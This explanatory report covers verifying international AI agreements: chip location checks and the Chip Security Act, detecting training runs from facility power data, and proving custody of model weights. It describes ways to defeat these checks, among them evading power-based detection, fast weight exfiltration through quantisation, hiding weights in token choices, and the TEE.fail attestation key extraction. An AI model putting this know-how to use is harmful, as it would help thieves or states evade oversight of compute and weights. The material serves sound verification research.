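The timing shows how far away the secret key is. If somebody copies the key out of a chip in Shanghai, a computer in Singapore can sign for that chip and the landmark will detect nothing unusual. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats this as the main security problem. It is hard to solve because the owner under suspicion has the chip and can spend months trying to extract the key.

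One possible remedy is to recognise each chip by its physical peculiarities, which are harder to copy than a number. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel report small-scale tests that identified previously measured chips with 100% accuracy at best. Picking one chip out of several million would be much harder than telling a few apart.

Even with a secure key, the check works only if the chip is connected and the owner lets it respond. Brass and Aarne describe it as a way for owners to make claims that others can verify, and say that it would not allow one-sided surveillance. A chip that stops responding might be in China, in a warehouse or broken. Somebody would have to visit the site to find out, but they would know which site to visit. If chips had to respond every day, a missing response would be noticed within a day.

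The landmark network would be cheap. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a scheme limited to catching smugglers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. US officials believe the trade in smuggled Nvidia products is worth billions, so either figure would be easy to justify if the checks worked. Transformer also mentions a demonstration on H100 chips and an IAPS estimate that full rollout could take as little as six months.

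### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It presented the software in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends chip readings to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says that the system uses these readings together with signal delay to assess whether chips are in their authorised locations. It works with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the two newer ones also supply a signed report that the components are genuine.

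On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software at neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia's stated aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

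Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as xAI's Colossus site has room for. That number doesn't show how well it would detect smuggling. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start or how it will establish locations in an audit. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that the location accuracy is about 20 miles (32 km) at best. A circle with that radius has more than four times the area of Singapore. This is precise enough to detect a server's move from Malaysia to Shanghai, if the server still responds, but not a move to another building in the same city.

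Congress may require some kind of check. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Earlier that month, the Justice Department had charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which follows a press release from the bill's supporters, says that the bill mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says that the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking, that existing security practices can count toward compliance, and that the commerce secretary may waive some rules.

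The committee's text supports the second reading. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved site. A timed reply is another option, and the Commerce Department would choose between them. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that the bill doesn't require audits to be random or unannounced. The objection is sound whether or not the story about Southeast Asia is true, because an owner who knows the date of an audit can arrange for the chips to be there. It would matter much less if the department chose timed replies.

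The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, two weeks after his remarks, the company announced that it would require tracking software at foreign neoclouds, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that tracking is infeasible.

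As of 4 December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval it needed had agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027. That version covers chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it would do little about chips that are already abroad and stay with their owner.

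### What a power meter can show about use

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without moving any of them. US rules to restrict such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. To enforce a limit on training, a verifier would have to know what the chips are computing as well as where they are. The power they draw gives some evidence of what they are computing.

When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate together for a fraction of a second, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. This cycle repeats about once a second, and the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it. Chips doing inference, which means answering users' questions, are at different stages from one another, so their total draw fluctuates without a steady rhythm.

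Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a test for this rhythm that uses a single meter on a building's supply. The difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, for example when one overheated chip slows all the others down. They borrowed a method from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, which can follow a tone as it changes pitch:

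1. Cut a five-minute power recording into 36 overlapping slices of 16 seconds.
2. In each slice, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each of 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that slice.
3. Find the path through the slices, one frequency per slice, that has the highest score.

The score is:

score = (sum of strengths along the path − sum of jumps) ÷ number of slices

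Strength is the logarithm of the fluctuation at that frequency divided by the median. A jump is the number of frequency steps between one slice and the next. A rhythm that drifts slowly scores high because the path can follow it with only small jumps, while random fluctuations score low because their strongest frequency jumps widely from slice to slice. In one example, a recording of inference scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

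The researchers simulated all the power recordings because they had no measurements from a real facility. Their model of training uses published figures, such as a drop in power of about 30% while chips exchange results. They designed the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real recordings.

The threshold was set so that 1% of the recordings from an honest site, one doing mainly inference, would trigger a false alarm. The test then detected between 96% and 100% of training runs whose operator wasn't trying to hide them, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Utility billing records, which often contain one figure every 15 minutes or longer, would therefore be useless.

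A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms every day. The researchers therefore combined a day's recordings into one decision, with an intended false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, the combined test raised three false alarms.

They also simulated operators who knew how the test worked and tried to defeat it. Most of the eight evasion strategies barely affected the test. The strongest version of the most effective one hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the combined test still caught 87% of those runs. It missed 26 of the 200 simulated, and with a sample of that size, the true miss rate could reasonably be anywhere from 9% to 18%. Watching for longer would not have helped much, because in 25 of the 26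 missed runs the evidence did not build up on average.

Evasion meant the operator needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model. That would lengthen a run the size of Grok 4's on 100,000 H100-equivalents from 73 days to about 141. But Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a model with 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the extra computation fell to 81% when they adjusted the training settings to suit the evasion. They don't know whether the figure would be similar for a leading model, or whether another evasion strategy would need less computation.

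**False matches.** The test detects a rhythm that inference can also produce, since some inference work runs in regular batches. In the simulations, a five-minute alarm had a likelihood ratio of at least 96, because it occurred in at least 96% of recordings of unconcealed training and 1% of the others. If real inference sites set it off 10% of the time, the ratio would be about 10. Nobody has published measurements of how often they do. Data centres may also install batteries to steady their demand on the grid, which could smooth out the rhythm before it reached the meter. A second meter between the batteries and the chips would still detect it.

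Power readings taken close to the chip are much more detailed than those from a facility meter. Kimpson and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp, who clamped a current probe around a graphics processor's power cables and took readings at 10 megahertz, about a million times faster than a typical facility meter. They could tell training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, and the method held up against many, but not all, attempts to disguise the work.

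This 97% is not directly comparable with the 96% for the building meter. Accuracy counts all correct labels, including those for innocent work, so it does not give the false-alarm rate. If half the samples were innocent, 97% accuracy could go with a false-alarm rate of up to 6%. The chip-level result has the advantage of coming from real hardware, but a checker would need a probe in every server, whereas one meter might cover a whole building.

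Processors also report their own power use, so the checker would not need to fit probes. In another 2026 study that Kimpson and colleagues cite, Rahman and Tajdari identified training from such reports with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when somebody had disguised them. The checker would also have to trust readings from hardware that the operator controls.

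*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged in 2024 that classifying workloads by their power use would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state were trying to cheat. The simulations give some reason for more hope, but a test at a real data centre would be much better evidence. The same report suggested that temporary access to the operator's code could help by giving the checker correctly labelled examples from that site. Kimpson and colleagues would similarly want recordings from the site known to contain no training.

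Both kinds of sensor have to be installed on site with the owner's consent and protected against tampering. They are remote only in that nobody has to stay and watch them. Satellites can't replace them, because the method needs at least two readings a second and a satellite provides at most a few pictures a day. Power metering is therefore an option for declared sites under an agreement, but not for sites whose owners refuse access.

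Some agreements might also allow a site to do small training runs or adjust existing models. The test would detect the rhythm of this permitted work too, and it can't measure how much computation a run has used.

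## Model weights: what a custody claim can and cannot be shown to mean

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of 2.1 terabytes. One large commercial drive can hold it, and a 10-gigabit network link can carry it in about 28 minutes:

1.05 × 10¹² × 2 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits a second = 1,680 seconds

Someone who wants to copy the weights faster can first shrink the file by rounding each parameter to fewer bits, which is called quantisation. The model loses some accuracy but still works. The table assumes that no other traffic shares the link during the copy.

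| Link speed | 2 bytes per parameter (2.1 TB) | 4 bits per parameter (0.525 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 47 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.7 hours | 70 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 28 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.8 minutes | 42 seconds |

Running the copy doesn't require a large site either. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the four-bit version fits in a single server with eight H100s. Serving millions of users would take far more chips, but a government that wanted the model for its own analysts or hackers could keep it in an ordinary office building, where satellite imagery wouldn't distinguish the server from other office equipment.

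Anyone who has the weights file can also change the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Users run these models on their own hardware, where the developer can't see what they do, and can remove the safety restrictions. A thief who obtains the weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, could do the same.

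### Why the nuclear methods fail

Inspectors could recover custody of Iran's enriched uranium because it is scarce, has mass, emits radiation and cannot be duplicated, but none of these properties helps a verifier check who has custody of model weights.

**Scarcity.** Few companies can train a leading model, just as few countries can enrich uranium. This limits the number of original models, but not the number of copies. Inspectors in Iran can check what they find against a total of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Inspectors of model weights would have no such total, because a developer makes new copies whenever it adds servers to answer users' questions. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up custody of them.

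A drive weighs practically the same whether it is full or empty. The material balance that inspectors use for uranium can't reveal whether someone has copied the model weights, because copying a file removes nothing.

Unlike uranium, model weights give off nothing that a detector could recognise, and an encrypted file of weights looks like any other encrypted file of the same size. A verifier who can read the drive can compare hashes, which are short numbers computed from files that change completely if even one bit of the file changes. A hash can therefore identify an exact copy, but not one that a thief has quantised or trained a little further. Inspectors can still count uranium-235 after the uranium has been enriched or diluted.

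**Duplication.** Finding the weights in the right building, unlike finding the whole uranium stock in one tunnel, shows nothing about other buildings.

A company that says it keeps a model's weights only in certain buildings is making three claims:

- it has the weights;
- they are in those buildings;
- no copy exists anywhere else.

Each needs different evidence.

### Showing that a developer has the weights

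A challenge-and-response test can show that a company has a particular file, even if the verifier has no copy to compare it with. Cryptographers published tests of this kind in 2007 for customers who wanted to be sure that a cloud company still had their data. For weights, a simple version would work like this:

1. The developer cuts the file into small blocks and computes a hash of each.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one number is left. It gives this number, called the root, to the verifier.
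3. Later, the verifier picks blocks at random and asks for them.
4. The developer sends each block along with the other hashes needed to get from that block to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes the root. If it matches, the block is genuine.

A 2.1-terabyte file split into 4,096-byte blocks has about 513 million blocks, and each reply needs 29 extra hashes. If the developer had lost 1% of the file, the chance that 300 random blocks would all miss the lost data is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Those 300 blocks would give the verifier only 1.2 megabytes of the weights, far too little to run the model.

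The verifier has to trust the hash function and its own random choices, but not the developer's computers. The weakness is in the second step, because the root commits the developer only to a particular file, which could contain an old model or random numbers. The verifier also needs evidence that the file contains the model the developer claims.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to check that a given model wrote a given text. The best in principle is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the developer prove that it ran the calculation correctly without revealing the weights. For models of the Llama 2 generation, producing the proof takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token (a word or part of a word), so it might be practical for an occasional test but is too slow for a working service.

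A method that takes less computation compares numbers from inside the model as it processes the text. A dishonest operator can defeat this method by writing any text and computing the matching numbers afterwards.

The most practical method is to run the model again. Models choose each word partly at random, but a checker who uses the same seed, the starting number for the random choices, should get nearly the same text. One version of this test distinguishes a model from its four-bit copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. However, the checker needs the real weights. The developer would have to hand them over or put them on a machine that both sides trust, and either option creates another copy to track.

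A company can use these tests to prove that it has the weights. If it is accused of stealing them, it can't use the tests to prove that it doesn't have them, because a company that fails the challenge could be either unable or unwilling to answer.

### Showing that the weights are at the stated place

Remote attestation is a signed cryptographic report from a chip or server about its identity and the software it is running. Combining a report that also covers the weights with the timed location check for chips can show roughly where a copy is:

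1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a way to check signatures made with it.
2. When the machine starts, it hashes each piece of software before running it. That software then hashes the weights as it loads them.
3. During the location check, the chip signs the hashes together with the landmark's random number.
4. The verifier checks the hashes as well as the signature and the reply time.

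If everything matches, a genuine chip had these weights loaded when it replied, and it was within the distance that the timing allows. To narrow the location to one building, an inspector would have to visit, record which chips are there and seal the racks. The machine may have loaded the weights over a network from storage in another city, so the report locates the copy in use but not necessarily the copy it came from.

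*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using similar reports to confirm that the weights a developer submits for safety testing are the ones it later deploys. The weights would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read its contents. The paper warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

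In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. With those keys, they could also make an Nvidia chip appear to be running in its protected mode when it wasn't. The attack requires physical access to the server, which an owner under suspicion would have.

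The verifier also has to trust the digital signatures that attestation depends on. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Digital signatures use mathematics related to that of encryption. If the discoveries extend to the signatures that chips use, someone could forge an attestation report without touching the chip. The public statements don't make clear whether they do.

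Rivals would also have to trust each other's suppliers. A Chinese verifier would rely on a key that an American chip designer created, and on the designer's assurance that nobody had kept a copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of on-chip methods and notes that states might have to replace insecure chips. It also lists locating models and data as an unsolved research problem, even on chips whose basic software the verifier has checked. An operator might disguise the weights, for example by scrambling them and having its own program unscramble them during use.

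### Why nobody can show that there is no other copy

Copying model weights doesn't change the original, so examining the original can't reveal whether it has been copied. A seal, a photograph or a signed report from the named building would look the same if someone held a second copy abroad. Finding the weights where they should be therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 on whether other copies exist, meaning it is no evidence either way.

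Observation can disprove a custody claim. If somebody offers a stolen model on a public website, outsiders can compare its answers with the original's. Rinberg and colleagues describe two statistical tests that do this using only the answers. But the tests show only that two sets of answers are similar, and outsiders would have no answers to compare if an intelligence agency ran its copy in private.

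A verifier can also establish that a particular drive no longer holds the weights. For example, the verifier fills a 4-terabyte drive with 4 terabytes of random data and later asks for random parts of that data back. If the drive returns them all correctly, it has no room for anything else. The verifier must know the drive's true capacity, and the test can't show whether somebody copied the weights before the verifier wiped them.

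A claim that only one set of copies of a model's weights exists would be most believable if monitoring had begun before training and had covered every route out of the cluster ever since. This would give verifiers continuity of knowledge about the weights, but it would be more fragile than for uranium. Inspectors who return to Isfahan after a year and a half can still weigh the uranium. If a verifier misses half an hour of traffic on a fast link, however, they may never again be able to rule out other copies of the weights.

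### Indirect evidence

The developer can still make an unauthorised copy less likely and show a verifier how it has done so. There are five main ways to do this, and each requires the verifier to trust somebody or something.

**Limits on outgoing data.** A model's text answers are tiny compared with its weights. A billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, come to 4 gigabytes. If a building could send out only that much each day, the 2.1-terabyte file would take 525 days to leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes keeping weights inside a closely monitored data centre with strong security as promising, because every copy in use would then be known.

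Many services send out much more data, and an intruder could hide the weights in it. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, so an intruder who controls the servers can encode the weights in the pattern of choices while the answers still read normally. In an example from Rinberg and colleagues, a 1-terabyte model sends out about 1 terabyte of data each day, so an intruder could in theory get the whole model out in about a day.

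The defence removes most of an intruder's choice over which words a server outputs. Each server has to pick its words using an agreed random seed, and a separate server reprocesses the answers with the same seed and looks for words that the model should not have picked. Processing a finished text is typically 3 to 10 times faster than writing it, so the check takes relatively little computing. An intruder keeps a little freedom because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so even an uncompromised server doesn't always match exactly.

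The researchers tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. On the largest, less than 0.5% of the traffic could still carry hidden information, which would lengthen the one-day theft to more than 200 days. At that rate, stealing the 2.1-terabyte model would take more than 400 days, by which time it might not be worth stealing. The false-alarm rate is less certain, since the paper gives it as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the main text. All four models are also much smaller than the one in the example.

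This defence protects an honest developer from an intruder. A foreign government that suspected the developer itself would have to trust that every cable out of the building ran through the checking server. Limits on the network also can't stop an employee from leaving with a drive. Rinberg and colleagues mention backups and development machines as other routes a thief could use.

An access log lists which accounts opened the weight file and when. To rely on it, a verifier must believe that it covers every route to the file and that no administrator could switch it off. Linking the entries with hashes exposes any later change to the log, but not events it never recorded. An intruder who uses an employee's stolen password appears in the log as that employee.

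**Hardware-held keys.** The developer can encrypt the weights and keep the key in a tamper-resistant module that releases it only to machines with a valid attestation report. A stolen file is useless without the key, but the key is only about 32 bytes long, so anyone who extracted it could copy it by hand. The verifier has to trust the makers of the module and the chips, as well as the attestation, which TEE.fail has shown to be vulnerable. It also has to trust that the developer kept no unencrypted copy from training.

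Auditors can check the developer's list of storage locations against its machines, interview staff and try to break into its systems. They can find poor practice and undeclared copies on the systems they examine, but a developer that wanted to hide a copy would not keep it there. Readers of the audit report have to trust the auditors' competence, their independence from the company that pays them, and the access they had.

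**Protected insiders.** Whistleblowers may know about a copy that no auditor would find. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* regards whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If each person who knows about a secret copy independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 99% when 50 people know, but only 19% when two know. One person can copy a file, but building a secret data centre takes hundreds of people, so insiders are more likely to expose a large operation that runs the stolen model than the theft itself.

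### Leaks that became public

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone posted a public download link. In January 2024 a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases the developer had shared the weights with others, and the leak became known because someone published them. A thief who kept a copy private would leave no such evidence, so the known cases probably understate how often weights are taken.

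In a more recent case, hackers broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, twice in October 2026. In the first intrusion, someone used stolen internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, attackers reached the company's development machines by breaking into the outside cloud provider that hosted them (Greig 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*).

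Fireworks AI said the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, specifies unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, but lists them among the losses from the whole incident and attributes most of the damage to the second intrusion. The weights appear not to have been the main target, since the attackers were a criminal group that wanted access credentials to resell.

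The company took about a month to establish this. Its first notice, on 9 October, reported access to internal secrets and no sign that anyone had reached model data. It first mentioned the weights in its update of 9 November. If a customer had asked between those dates where copies of its model were, the company's answer would have been honest but possibly wrong. The update does not make clear whether the intruders copied the weights or only reached the systems that held them.

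One customer, Notion, disconnected its systems from Fireworks after hearing of the incident on 2 November and deleted all its data there. This was sensible, but it could not affect anything the intruders had already taken.

### What developers have published

Leading developers describe their security measures in general terms. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, from May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time. They included a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that store them. It explained that because the weights are large, a slow enough link would give staff time to notice a theft. The measures were designed to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not cover state programmes or sophisticated insiders.

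OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from June 2025, gave a similar but shorter list for the company's own weights: access control, hardened infrastructure, controls on outgoing data, and monitoring. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends how well developers should protect weights once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. These recommendations don't show what protection Google DeepMind has in place.

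None of these documents names the buildings where the weights are. A public list would help thieves, so a developer could reasonably refuse to publish one but still show it to an auditor in confidence. No leading developer appears to have published an outside audit of where it keeps its weights.

DeepMind's recommendations refer to a scale that the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer's security would probably stop:

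- **SL1:** amateurs;
- **SL2:** professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort;
- **SL3:** organised cybercriminals and insiders;
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the most capable state agencies;
- **SL5:** most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two people familiar with the matter, and Daily Sabah notes that Reuters could not verify the report. In Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied the companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at SL3. She said that better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access,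 which could slow the companies' research.

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged gaps in its defences against sophisticated insiders and state hackers, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The admission is more believable than a claim to be secure would be, because the company gains little by making it.

A RAND security level describes how hard the weights would be to steal, not whether anyone has stolen them. But a developer at SL3 has little basis for promising that no government has a copy. It could sincerely state that the weights are only in its own buildings and be wrong, so a verifier could not confirm the claim just by establishing that the developer was honest.

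### Who has to check

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, comes closest to requiring a record of custody. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for a secure internal register of every device and location where signatories store unreleased weights, although they may use other measures that achieve the same end.

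An auditor checking custody would want to start with a register like this. The code provides for independent security reviews in some circumstances but does not specifically require an outsider to compare the register with the machines. Such a comparison would show whether the developer knew where its own copies were, but it could not reveal a stolen copy, because the register would not list it.

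California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer, but not to have anyone audit where the weights are.

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It is voluntary, so it does not legally require anyone to audit where weights are held. An auditor appointed under it could examine weight storage if the company agreed.

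On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so they could assess what the models can do and how well the safety measures work. Evaluators with that access might also be able to check a developer's records of its copies of the weights, but they would need a mandate.
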